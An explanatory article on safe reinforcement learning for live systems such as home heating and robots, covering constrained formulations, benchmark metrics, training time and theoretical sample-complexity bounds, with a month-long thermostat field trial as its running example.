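# Data efficiency of safe reinforcement learning and whether it can learn on practical timescales

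## Learning on a live system and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and shifts its later choices toward those that scored well. Much of this learning takes place in games and simulators, where mistakes harm nobody and trials run as fast as the computer allows. A live system is a real machine, plant or service, such as a robot, a cooling plant, or the heating of an occupied house. Each trial on a live system takes real time, and some errors are unacceptable. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep those errors within limits. Whether it can be used in practice depends on how much data it needs and how long the data take to collect.

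### A thermostat that learns

For a month in early 2025, a reinforcement learning program set the thermostat of an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran the trial, described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, without first building a simulator of the house. Three of the four earlier field trials in homes had relied on a simulator, and the four together lasted 43 days.

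The program is the *agent*. Once an hour it received the indoor temperature, the heating's power draw, and forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine. This information is the *state*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes the state of the world from what the agent observes of it, although theorists often assume they are the same. They differed in Indiana, where the agent read a sensor in the return air duct and the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. As a result, the heating sometimes stopped earlier than the agent had planned.

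The agent's *action* was a new temperature setpoint, in steps of half a degree. Its *policy*, the rule that turns a state into an action, used a simple model of how heat moves through the house. The agent planned the next 24 hours with that model, applied the first hour of the plan, and then planned again. To calculate the *reward*, the score for each outcome, the designers charged 15 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, an additional amount for peak power, and three dollars per hour for each degree the house was off the occupants' schedule (18 °C from midnight to six, 20 °C otherwise). At those prices, one degree of discomfort for one hour cost as much as 20 kilowatt-hours. Every midnight the agent compared its predictions with the day's measurements, corrected the model, and adjusted its planning weights to increase the reward.

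One decision and the observation that follows it make an *interaction*, also called a step or a sample. An *episode* is a run of interactions from a start to a reset. A robot arm can return to its starting pose after each attempt, but a house has no such reset. *Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulated heat pump's running time into one-week episodes, and suggests that in a real house an ordinary controller could take over for a few hours between episodes in place of a reset.

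After correction for the weather, the Indiana agent used about 21% less heat pump energy than constant-setpoint operation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 38%. Part of the saving came from keeping the house colder, at 18.3 °C on average instead of 19.9 °C. When Mulayim and colleagues also corrected for indoor temperature, the saving fell to 8%. The occupants reported discomfort three times.

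### Why trial and error needs data

If the house is warm at seven in the morning, the cause may be a good decision at four, a mild night, or somebody cooking breakfast. A learner needs data from many mornings to tell these explanations apart, and it needs still more because situations vary. In the simulated house of Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues, the state consists of 19 numbers: the time, the indoor temperature, and the current values and six-hour forecasts of outdoor temperature and electricity price. Although the only two actions are heat pump on and heat pump off, a standard learner took about 30 weeks to settle. At one decision an hour, that is about 5,000 decisions, which is very few for a learner playing a computer game but takes longer than a heating season in a house.

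The same researchers reached better results in 5 weeks by having the agent fit a model of the house and practise against it between the real weeks. The model had to predict only the indoor temperature. Switching a heat pump changes neither the weather nor the price of electricity, so recorded values could fill in the rest. (The simulation also supplied perfect forecasts, which no real house has.)

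To find a better action, an agent must sometimes try one whose result is uncertain. This is called *exploration*, while choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge is called *exploitation*. Exploration can conflict with safety because the most informative trial may be one that the occupants would never accept. The Indiana agent only exploited. At the end of the month, most of its model's parameters were still drifting, and the one for sunshine had turned negative, which would mean that sunlight cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues name the lack of exploration and the gap between planned and executed actions as likely causes.

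### Reward, cost and budget

The thermostat's designers put discomfort inside the reward, as a penalty. A penalty is a price, and a large enough saving of electricity can pay it. Where some harm should not be for sale, researchers usually turn to the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which keeps harm in a separate account. Each step t produces a reward rₜ and also a *cost* cₜ, a number that records unsafe events such as a collision or a degree outside the comfort band. The *budget* d is the most cost that the designers allow. For an episode of T steps, the task is to find the policy that achieves

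**maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d**

where E stands for the average over everything random: the weather, the noise, the starting conditions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note a further benefit of the separate account, which is that an agent cannot earn a high score through harmful behaviour.

Many algorithms solve this problem by returning to a penalty on cost, but with an adjustable weight. The weight rises while the estimated cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed and adjustable weights on a simulated heat pump. In that building, at least, the formulation of the comfort requirement affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did. Switching from the largest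 fixed penalty in their main comparison to a constraint changed energy use by 7 to 33%, whereas the choice of algorithm at that penalty changed it by at most 2%.

### Four meanings of "safe"

The formula leaves open when the constraint has to hold, and for whom. Published claims of safety differ widely on this point.

The weakest formal guarantee covers only the final policy. An agent might let the house fall to 8 °C on several January nights, learn from this how fast the rooms lose heat, and by March run the heating within budget. Its final policy is safe, even though the house was too cold while it learned. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), many CMDP algorithms give only this kind of guarantee and may break the constraint during learning.

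*Safety during learning* is stricter. It requires the policy used in every training episode to keep its expected cost within d. According to Wendl and colleagues, poor reward during training (which theorists count as regret) is tolerable, but an unsafe episode is not. This requirement still limits only the average cost. Suppose the weekly budget is 14 degree-hours, where one degree-hour is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour. A policy that leaves the house seven degrees too cold for two hours on one night each week stays within budget, although the people in the house would not consider that night safe.

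Averages can also hide bad episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well inside a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has four times the budgeted cost. When the paper tested one standard algorithm on a simulated navigation task with the same budget, the mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The algorithm also earned only about a ninth of the reward of the less cautious algorithms it was compared with. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a related problem within a single run, where low cost early on can offset a dangerous stretch later. A robot may meet its budget as calculated from the starting point and still enter a crowded passage where the risk from then on is too high.

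A stricter requirement limits the cost at every step rather than on average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as c ≤ ξ with probability one at each step, where ξ is the limit. They also describe an intermediate form, which caps the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. That probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a CMDP budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode keeps the chance of any unsafe step at or below 1%. Budgets common in benchmarks, such as 25, give no such protection.

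Sometimes no controller can meet strict limits. In Liebeskind and colleagues' simulated building, an episode can begin outside the comfort band and the plant has no cooling, so zero violation at every step is impossible from the outset.

In the remaining sense, "safe" means that engineers restrict what the agent can command, and people watch and can intervene, with no theorem involved. In the Indiana trial, a fixed rule blocked every setpoint below 17 °C, and the occupants could file a complaint at any time. The rule limited the air temperature only while the heat pump worked and the messages arrived, and failures of outside services or sensors interrupted the trial five times.

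However, supervision can catch problems that a formal limit misses. Two of the three complaints came when the house was at 18 °C, which was above the minimum and matched the occupants' stated preference for that hour. They were uncomfortable even though the temperature would have satisfied a constraint based on their own schedule.

### What someone must know before the first action

An agent cannot guarantee safe learning without some prior knowledge of the system it controls. If it operates a heating switch but doesn't know which position turns the heating on, either position could freeze the pipes, and caution doesn't help it choose. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) states that, for a simple class of control problems, no first action is safe in every possible case without prior knowledge of how the system responds. Random trial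 doesn't solve this because, as *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) observes, the agent would have to visit a bad state before it could label that state as bad.

Theorists therefore assume a starting point. *DOPE* (2021), an algorithm for small decision problems, assumes one policy is known in advance to satisfy the constraint. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) also requires the known policy to stay below the budget by a definite margin. Vignola and colleagues start from a set of plausible models of the system and assume that at least one policy keeps its cost below the budget by some margin under every model in the set. An agent can then expand what it certifies as safe as data arrive. The guarantee depends on these starting assumptions, so the proof no longer applies if, for example, the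 real system lies outside the set of plausible models.

This knowledge usually comes from a simulator with a known bound on its error, logged data, human demonstrations, or an existing controller that the system's operators trust. In the Indiana trial, the agent learned before going live to imitate 29 days of the house's own records from November 2023, when the heat pump maker's control system was running. Mulayim and colleagues describe the result as a safe if suboptimal start. The 17 °C rule did hold, but the house turned cold at once and the first complaint came on the second day. Records of acceptable behaviour do not necessarily contain the reasons for it, and imitation had left the agent's planning weight on temperature close to zero. The weight jumped during the first day of live updates.

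### Logs, simulators and the live system

Agents can get their experience in three ways, which differ in how fast they supply data. In *online learning*, the agent acts on the live system and updates its policy from the results. The data come from the same system the agent has to control, but they arrive no faster than that system produces them.

*Learning from logged data* uses records of the existing controller, so training adds no new risk and requires no waiting if the records already exist. A learner can find out little from them about actions the old controller never took. In the November records from Indiana, the setpoint was mostly constant, which Mulayim and colleagues suspect made it harder to learn how the house responds to heating.

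*Learning in simulation* almost entirely avoids the wait for real-time data. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each of their agents on 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, across 128 simulated houses in parallel. Collecting that much data from one real house would take 34 years. But building a simulator for every house brings back the engineering labour that learning was supposed to save.

An agent developed in simulation can work in a real building, but few studies get that far. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes an agent that Silvestri and colleagues developed on a simplified model fitted to measured data. Over a two-month cooling season in the real building, it held the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The review also cites an earlier survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies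 had reached a real building.

Many projects combine the three, as the Indiana trial did when it began with logs and continued online. Its agent changed its behaviour within one or two days, but after a month most of its estimates had not settled. Whether that counts as fast depends on how soon the agent has to beat the controller it replaces, and on what the people living with it will tolerate until then. Live systems on any timescale raise the same question of whether an agent can become useful soon enough without causing unacceptable harm.

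## Measuring data efficiency when mistakes count

The Indiana trial covered one house during one winter, so nobody could rerun the same month with another algorithm to see whether it learned faster. Researchers instead compare algorithms on benchmarks, which are simulated tasks that anyone can repeat under the same rules. Many benchmarks in safe reinforcement learning derive from Safety Gym, which the AI company OpenAI released in 2019.

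### Safety Gym and its successors

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot does a job on a cluttered floor. There are three robots. Point moves and turns on a flat plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls in each. The robot's job is to reach a series of goal positions, press whichever button is highlighted, or push a box to a target. It has to avoid danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so memorising a route doesn't help. Three robots, three jobs and two densities of clutter make 18 environments.

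The cost is 1 for a step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 for any other step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so the robot may act unsafely in 2.5% of its steps. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. A Point robot that exactly meets the budget throughout training therefore takes 250,000 unsafe steps, which few physical robots would survive.

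In the first results, a standard algorithm (PPO) with an adjustable penalty on cost brought its final cost close to the budget across the 18 environments, but earned only 24% as much reward as plain PPO, which ignores cost. On Doggo, the penalized version earned almost no reward, although plain PPO had learned to walk. In its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI said it hoped developers would one day use such measurements to test their systems, and that governments might base safety standards on them.

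Researchers have since moved to Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 suite that *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls the modern successor to Safety Gym. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the old settings of 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25. In its tests, two older algorithms earned higher returns but never found a safe policy. The paper's new method also broke the constraint often on the navigation tasks.

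The newest suite, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), uses much more data. It runs the simulation on graphics processors, at a peak of about a million steps a second, and makes most of the inherited tasks harder. *CRAX* trained every algorithm for 500 million steps, 50 times as long as the original Point runs, and kept the budget at 25. None of the seven safe algorithms was best in all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. PPO with an adjustable penalty stayed within budget in 96% of the combinations but had the best safe reward in only two. P3O stayed within budget in 71% and had the best safe reward in eight. Faster simulators make such experiments quick to run, but they also reduce the pressure to develop algorithms that learn from little data.

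### How fast a learner improves

The most direct measure of data efficiency is the number of interactions a learner needs to reach a chosen return, which is the total reward of an episode. Theorists use *sample complexity*, the number of interactions or episodes needed for the policy to come within a stated distance of the best one with a given probability, such as 95%. Both numbers depend on the chosen target, since a learner can reach 80% of the best return quickly and never reach 90%. The return also doesn't necessarily show how many tasks the learner completed. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that in the Goal tasks, the robot also earns reward for moving toward the goal, and its total can turn negative if it moves away.

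Some researchers set the target for a run by its own final performance, which can make a failed run appear to learn quickly. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) tested safeguards, which are pieces of code that replace unsafe actions with safe ones. They counted a run as converged once its return came within 5% of its final policy's return. On a simulated pendulum with one of the safeguards, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, converged after 2,504 steps. A method that uses the simulator's equations to calculate how each action changes the reward took 23,360 steps. But soft actor-critic ended with an average return of −1,083, against −8 for the slower method (higher is better). According to Walter and colleagues, soft actor-critic was close to optimal at the first test and got worse afterwards, so it had already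 passed the low target set by its poor final policy. They describe a similar effect in another comparison, where they call one variant's low step count an artefact of its worse policy.

In the same study, Walter and colleagues also report the share of runs that never converge. They leave these runs out of the averages, so the −8 describes eight runs out of ten. In their household energy task, PPO had the best average return under that safeguard, but three of its ten runs never converged. Someone with one building gets only one run, so they would want to know how often runs fail. This share is a rough estimate when there are few runs. If the true failure rate were 25%, a set of ten runs would still show no failures about 6% of the time.

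Averages over only a few runs are also unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues repeated each experiment with up to 20 random seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was the mean plus or minus about 90%. With three, as in the original Safety Gym experiments, it was plus or minus 40%, and with five it was 22%. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

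Measuring return after a fixed number of interactions avoids the choice of a target and gives every run a score, including the failures. But two learners can get the same score even if one became good much earlier, and the ranking can depend on the number of interactions chosen. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plots return and cost against interactions for the whole run. Tomilin and colleagues condense the reward curve into one number, the area under it as a fraction of what the best final policy would have earned over the same span. The ranking by this number differs from the ranking by final reward.

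*Regret* measures the path in units of lost reward. If V\* is the expected return of the best safe policy and Vₖ that of the policy used in episode k, then over K episodes

**cumulative regret = (V\* − V₁) + (V\* − V₂) + … + (V\* − V_K)**

**simple regret = V\* − V_final**

Suppose the best safe heating policy saves 10 dollars a week. A learner that saves 9 dollars in each of ten weeks has a cumulative regret of 10 dollars and a simple regret of 1 dollar. A learner that saves nothing for nine weeks and then finds the best policy has a cumulative regret of 90 dollars and a simple regret of zero. Wendl and colleagues criticise guarantees on simple regret because they allow arbitrarily poor performance while the agent explores. Cumulative regret doesn't distinguish a single loss at the beginning from small losses that will continue forever. It can also fall when the agent behaves unsafely, because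 a policy that ignores the budget may earn more than V\*.

### How much harm it does on the way

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that many benchmark comparisons consider only the return and cost of the final policy. This omits the safety violations that occur during training. Ray and colleagues recommended counting all of them, using the agent's training experience instead of separate test episodes. They measure the *cost rate*, which is the total cost in training divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, a run whose average episode meets the budget has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

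Total cost corresponds directly to the number of unsafe steps, but it grows with the length of the run. The cost rate corrects for length by averaging over the run, so a long period with few unsafe steps can offset a start with many. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also note that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

Theorists usually measure violations against the budget, and here a small difference in the formula matters a great deal. Write Cₖ for the expected cost of the policy used in episode k, d for the budget, and [x]₊ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, define constraint violation by adding first and cutting off negative values afterwards:

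**signed violation = [(C₁ − d) + (C₂ − d) + … + (C_K − d)]₊**

The stricter measure cuts off first and adds afterwards:

**excess violation = [C₁ − d]₊ + [C₂ − d]₊ + … + [C_K − d]₊**

In an example with four episodes and a budget of 25, the best safe policy earns a reward of 10 per episode. The agent alternates between a reckless policy and an overcautious one.

| Episode | Cost | Cost minus budget | Excess only | Reward | Regret |
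|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 20 | 14 | −4 |
| 2 | 5 | −20 | 0 | 6 | +4 |
| 3 | 45 | +20 | 20 | 14 | −4 |
| 4 | 5 | −20 | 0 | 6 | +4 |
| Sum | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The signed violation and the cumulative regret are both zero. By these measures the agent has learned the task fully and done no harm, although half its episodes had a cost of almost twice the budget. The excess violation is 40, all of it from those two episodes. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the excess violation can never be smaller than the signed violation. A guarantee of zero excess violation therefore also guarantees zero signed violation, but the reverse is not true.

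*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) named the effect "error cancellations". In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) trace it to the adjustable penalties that many safe algorithms use. The penalty rises after unsafe episodes until the policy becomes too cautious, then falls until the policy becomes unsafe again. The average of these policies can approach the right answer while the policy in use keeps overshooting it. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode. Driving very carefully in the next episode doesn't make up for the crash.

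An algorithm can avoid much of this by choosing the penalty differently. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, studied a supervisor that chooses among ready-made controllers before each episode. Their penalty depends only on the current estimates of cost, with no credit for past good behaviour. It is zero when the estimated cost fits the budget, and otherwise just large enough to bring the estimate down to the budget, up to a cap. On benchmark quadrotor and building tasks, the excess violation was 6 to 9 times lower than with penalties driven by the signed sum. This measure still averages over conditions, so a policy can meet the budget across all weather conditions together but exceed it on every cold day. Pandit and colleagues give a separate version of the algorithm for a budget that must hold in each condition.

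Ray and colleagues had considered counting only the cost above the budget, but decided against it. They argued that equal total costs usually mean equal risk, whether or not they fall below a threshold. With a budget of 25, an agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has no excess, and neither does an agent that incurs no cost, though only the first does anything unsafe. Tomilin and colleagues chose to count the excess. The total is the better measure if every unsafe step does a little damage, and the excess is better if people have agreed to accept costs up to the budget.

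Neither sum shows whether the harm came in one episode or in hundreds. Wendl and colleagues therefore report the largest cost recorded during training and compare it with the budget. This measure suits irreversible damage, but it gives the same result for a learner with one bad episode as for a learner with a thousand equally bad ones. Each recorded cost is by default an average over 128 trajectories, so a single disastrous trajectory might barely raise it.

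### Why speed and safety belong together

Two hypothetical learners train on a task with 1,000-step episodes and a cost budget of 25 per episode. Both end with the same safe policy and the same return. The fast learner reaches it in 200 episodes, each with a cost of 85. The slow learner needs 1,000 episodes, each with a cost of 20.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions to reach the target | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
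| Total cost in training | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.085 | 0.020 |
| Excess violation | 12,000 | 0 |
| Largest cost in an episode | 85 | 20 |

The fast learner needed one fifth as many interactions as the slow learner. Its total cost was also lower because it stopped sooner, even though it exceeded the cost budget in every episode and the slow learner never did. The fast learner may well be the right choice if the cost counts scuffed floor tiles, but it is unacceptable if the cost counts contacts with people, however quickly it learns.

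In the CRAX experiments, P3O also learned fastest on average and violated the budget most among the four algorithms whose training curves Tomilin and colleagues analysed. On a task in which a humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit, its average overshoot during training was larger than the budget itself. Three of the four algorithms exceeded the budget on this task at some point, but all four met it at the end, so a table of final results would show no difference in safety.

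Ray and colleagues proposed a rule for comparing agents. An agent whose final policy breaks the constraint ranks below every agent whose final policy meets it. If two agents meet it after equal training, one ranks higher only if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The rule leaves many pairs unranked, including a faster learner with more accidents and a slower one with fewer. Measurements can't rank these pairs, because someone has to decide how to weigh accidents against learning speed.

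Speed and safety don't always conflict. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that filters that block unsafe actions can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, while the agent performs at least as well as standard constrained algorithms. Walter and colleagues found that safeguards mostly helped PPO on the balancing tasks, where keeping the pendulum safe also means keeping it upright and the safeguard steers exploration toward useful states. But their safeguards required advance knowledge of which actions were safe, and interaction counts seldom reflect the effort of obtaining that knowledge.

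### Data spent before the count begins

A learning curve usually starts when the agent first acts, but the agent may already have used a great deal of data by then. In one experiment by Wendl and colleagues, the online learning curves exclude the 2 million logged transitions used to obtain the fallback policy, a cautious policy the agent can switch to. Those transitions came from a Safety Gym task with the Point robot and would fill 2,000 full episodes, a fifth of the training run that Ray and colleagues gave the same robot.

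Whether these data should count depends on where they came from. Logs that an existing controller would have produced anyway can be left out. If engineers have to send a robot out to collect the data, the total should include the hours and any accidents. It should also include the work of building a simulator if the fallback policy comes from one.

Tomilin and colleagues made a fair comparison by counting the steps from both stages of training. They first trained an agent without constraints and then retrained it to be safe, splitting the usual number of steps between the two stages. The unconstrained pretraining helped on one of the four tasks they tested. On another, three of the four algorithms ended above the safety budget after the transfer.

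The data used for tuning is even less visible, because published curves show the run with the good settings. Every algorithm has settings that somebody must choose, normally by training it many times and keeping the best result. On a box-pushing task in CRAX, lowering one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three safe algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81. On a live system, testing each rejected setting would have required more interactions, and some would have caused accidents.

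### From interactions to calendar time

For a live system, the conversion from interactions to calendar time is

**calendar time = interactions ÷ (decisions per hour × units in parallel) + resets + evaluation**

For a single unit, with no resets and no evaluation, the 10 million interactions of a Safety Gym run come to the following.

| Pace of decisions | Time for 10 million interactions | Interactions in one year |
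|---|---|---|
| 60 per second | 46 hours | 1.9 billion |
| One per 30 seconds | 9.5 years | 1.05 million |
| One per 5 minutes | 95 years | 105,000 |
| One per hour | 1,140 years | 8,766 |
| Two per day | 13,700 years | 730 |

At 60 decisions a second, the slow learner in the earlier example needs just under five hours and the fast one 56 minutes, so few operators would accept 12,000 units of excess cost to save about four hours. At one decision every five minutes, the slow learner needs nine and a half years and the fast one almost two. Choosing the slow learner then adds more than seven years, and neither learner is practical.

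Running machines in parallel shortens data collection. A hundred machines, each making a decision every five minutes, would together collect 10 million interactions in about eleven and a half months. But the machines have to be similar enough for data from one to be useful for another, and a bad policy affects all of them at once. Decisions made at the same moment also can't use each other's results, so running a hundred machines for one day may produce less learning than running one machine for a hundred days.

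Resets can take longer than learning. At 60 decisions a second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 17 seconds, so 10,000 episodes take 46 hours. If carrying the robot back to its starting place takes 30 seconds each time, resets add another 83 hours. Evaluation adds more. Tomilin and colleagues score each final policy over 128 episodes, which takes moments in a simulator. With 1,000 steps per episode, the same test would take 36 minutes on a robot that makes 60 decisions a second, and well over a year on a machine that makes one every five minutes.

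Training speed in a simulator is a poor guide to data efficiency. On one graphics processor, PPO completed 500 million steps on a simulated robot arm in 13 minutes, while soft actor-critic took 41 minutes because it reused each stored transition about 16 times. Each simulated second contains 50 steps, so a single physical arm would need about 116 days for either run. The extra 28 minutes of computing would be worthwhile if they saved even one day of physical trials.

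The table cannot be used to predict how long a particular system will take, since nobody has shown that a cooling plant needs as many decisions as a simulated robot. A robot making 60 decisions a second observes almost the same scene each time, whereas a plant may change a good deal in the five minutes between decisions. The simulated heat pump of Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues needed only about 5,000 decisions, which a robot at 60 a second would make in 83 seconds.

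## The price of a safety constraint in small decision problems

The number of interactions a task needs is easy to convert into calendar time, but for most live systems nobody knows that number. Theorists can prove what it is, up to constant factors, for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. An example is a heating controller that distinguishes ten temperature bands, has five heating levels, and makes 20 decisions before each reset. Everything the agent has to learn about this system fits in a table with 1,000 rows, one for each combination of band, level and step. Each row lists the probabilities of the ten bands that could come next.

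### Two goals for the finished policy

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the number of decisions in an episode. Each decision earns a reward between 0 and 1 and has a cost between 0 and 1, so neither can add up to more than H in an episode. As before, d is the budget and V\* is the expected return of the best policy that stays within it. At the end of training the learner returns a policy with expected return V and expected cost C. Theorists ask one of two things of this policy:

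**relaxed feasibility:  V ≥ V\* − ε  and  C ≤ d + ε**

**strict feasibility:  V ≥ V\* − ε  and  C ≤ d**

Here ε is the error the user will tolerate. The relaxed goal applies the same ε to reward and cost, which can allow a large relative overrun when the budget is small. With a budget of 0.5 and an ε of 1, a policy could have a cost of 1.5, three times the budget, and still meet the goal.

In February 2026 Liu and colleagues proved that one algorithm can reach either goal, with a probability as close to certainty as the user likes. The number of episodes it needs is of the order of

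**relaxed:  S·A·H³ / ε²**

**strict:  S·A·H⁵ / (ε²·ζ²)**

These formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The symbol ζ (zeta) is the *Slater constant*, the gap between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy. If the budget is 5 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 3, then ζ is 2.

The relaxed formula is the same as the known minimum for learning with no constraint, so a constraint that allows small violations does not increase the order of the data requirement. The strict goal multiplies the requirement by (H/ζ)². Because no policy can have a negative cost, ζ never exceeds the budget, so a tight budget makes this factor large. With 20 decisions per episode and a budget of 1, the factor is at least 400.

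### How the algorithm works

The agent first estimates the table from counts. If heating level 3 in band 4 at step 7 led to band 5 in 30 of 40 trials, it estimates that probability at 75%. It updates the estimates only when the number of trials of some combination has doubled. Updating infrequently limits the dependence between the estimates and the policies based on them, which makes tight error bounds possible.

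To encourage exploration, the agent then adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward and subtracts a similar bonus from its estimated cost. The bonuses are large for actions it has rarely tried and shrink with more trials. Unfamiliar actions therefore look more rewarding and safer than they would from the data alone, so the agent tries them.

Because the adjusted costs are too low, a plan that appears to meet the budget may exceed it. The agent compensates by planning with a tighter budget, d − Δ, when the goal is strict, but plans with a slightly looser one, d + ε/2, when the goal is relaxed.

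To find a policy that fits the planning budget, the agent puts an adjustable penalty λ on each unit of cost. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward minus λ times the estimated cost, which it can do by working backwards from the last step of the episode. It then adjusts λ according to whether this policy exceeds the budget, and plans again. These rounds of planning use no new data. The agent then picks one of the resulting policies at random, runs it for one real episode, and adds what it observed to the counts. After the last episode, it returns a mixture of all the policies from training.

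The relaxed formula follows from Liu and colleagues' result that the total reward lost over K episodes grows roughly as √(SAH³K). The average loss per episode is therefore roughly √(SAH³/K). The final mixture has the same average loss because it consists of the same policies. Setting this loss equal to ε and solving for K gives SAH³/ε² episodes. The same calculation limits how far the average cost exceeds the budget.

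### Why a small Slater constant makes data expensive

For the strict goal, the margin Δ must be larger than the remaining error in the cost, or the final policy could exceed the budget. But a larger margin reduces the reward. One way to lower the average cost by Δ is to replace the best policy with the safest one in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. Each replacement loses at most H in reward, so the average loss is at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss below half of ε, Liu and colleagues set Δ to εζ/(2H).

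With H = 20, ε = 1 and ζ = 2, the margin is only 0.05, so the agent has to get the cost right to within about 0.05 per episode, although an error of 1 in the reward is acceptable. Apart from constants, the strict goal requires precision finer by a factor of H/ζ, which takes (H/ζ)² times as many episodes because statistical error falls with the square root of the amount of data.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions. With illustrative numbers added, the first action gives a reward of 20 and exceeds the budget by ζ, while the second gives no reward and stays below the budget by ζ. The best safe policy chooses each action half the time, for an average reward of 10.

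Suppose the agent overestimates the cost of the second action by 0.2 and knows everything else exactly. If ζ is 2, it chooses the second action about 53% of the time and earns 9.5. If ζ is 0.2, the second action appears to use the whole budget, so the agent can never choose the first action and earns nothing. If the agent instead underestimates the cost by 0.2 and ζ is 2, its policy exceeds the budget by about 0.1. The relaxed goal allows this at ε = 1, but the strict goal does not.

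The strict goal requires this much data because the final policy must have zero violation and also earn nearly the best reward. A policy that only has to be safe requires less. An engineer could run the relaxed version of the algorithm with the budget lowered by ε, and the returned policy would respect the true budget after the smaller number of episodes. With the numbers above, however, lowering the budget by 1 could reduce the reward by up to 10, half the most that an episode can earn.

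### How much data every algorithm needs

The result of Liu and colleagues is an upper bound on the data their algorithm needs. Vaswani and colleagues proved a lower bound for the strict goal, which means that every algorithm needs at least this much data on some problem of the given size. Their learner can query a simulator for any state and action, and its task never ends. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1−γ) replaces the episode length H.

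The proof uses a reference task and a family of almost identical tasks, each of which differs from it in a single transition probability. This difference hardly changes the reward, but it changes which policies are within the limit. A learner therefore has to detect the difference, and testing one action gives no information about the others.

Liu and colleagues point out that the lower bound also applies to live systems. A simulator can reproduce anything an agent experiences on a live system, so an agent that needed less data than the bound on a live system would also need less in the simulator, which the bound rules out. More surprisingly, their upper bound for live learning matches the lower bound, so an agent that has to reach each state by its own actions needs no more data, in order of magnitude, than one that can jump to any state in a simulator.

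Two other papers extend these results. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) covers systems that run without resets, such as a house or a cooling plant, and measures the average reward and cost per step. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) covers learners that must meet several limits at once.

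| Setting | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Live system with episodes (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes |
| Simulator, discounted reward (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples |
| Simulator, average reward (Wei and colleagues) | SA(B+L)/ε² samples | SA(B+L)/(ε²ζ²) samples |
| Simulator, m constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | m·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples | m³·SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples |

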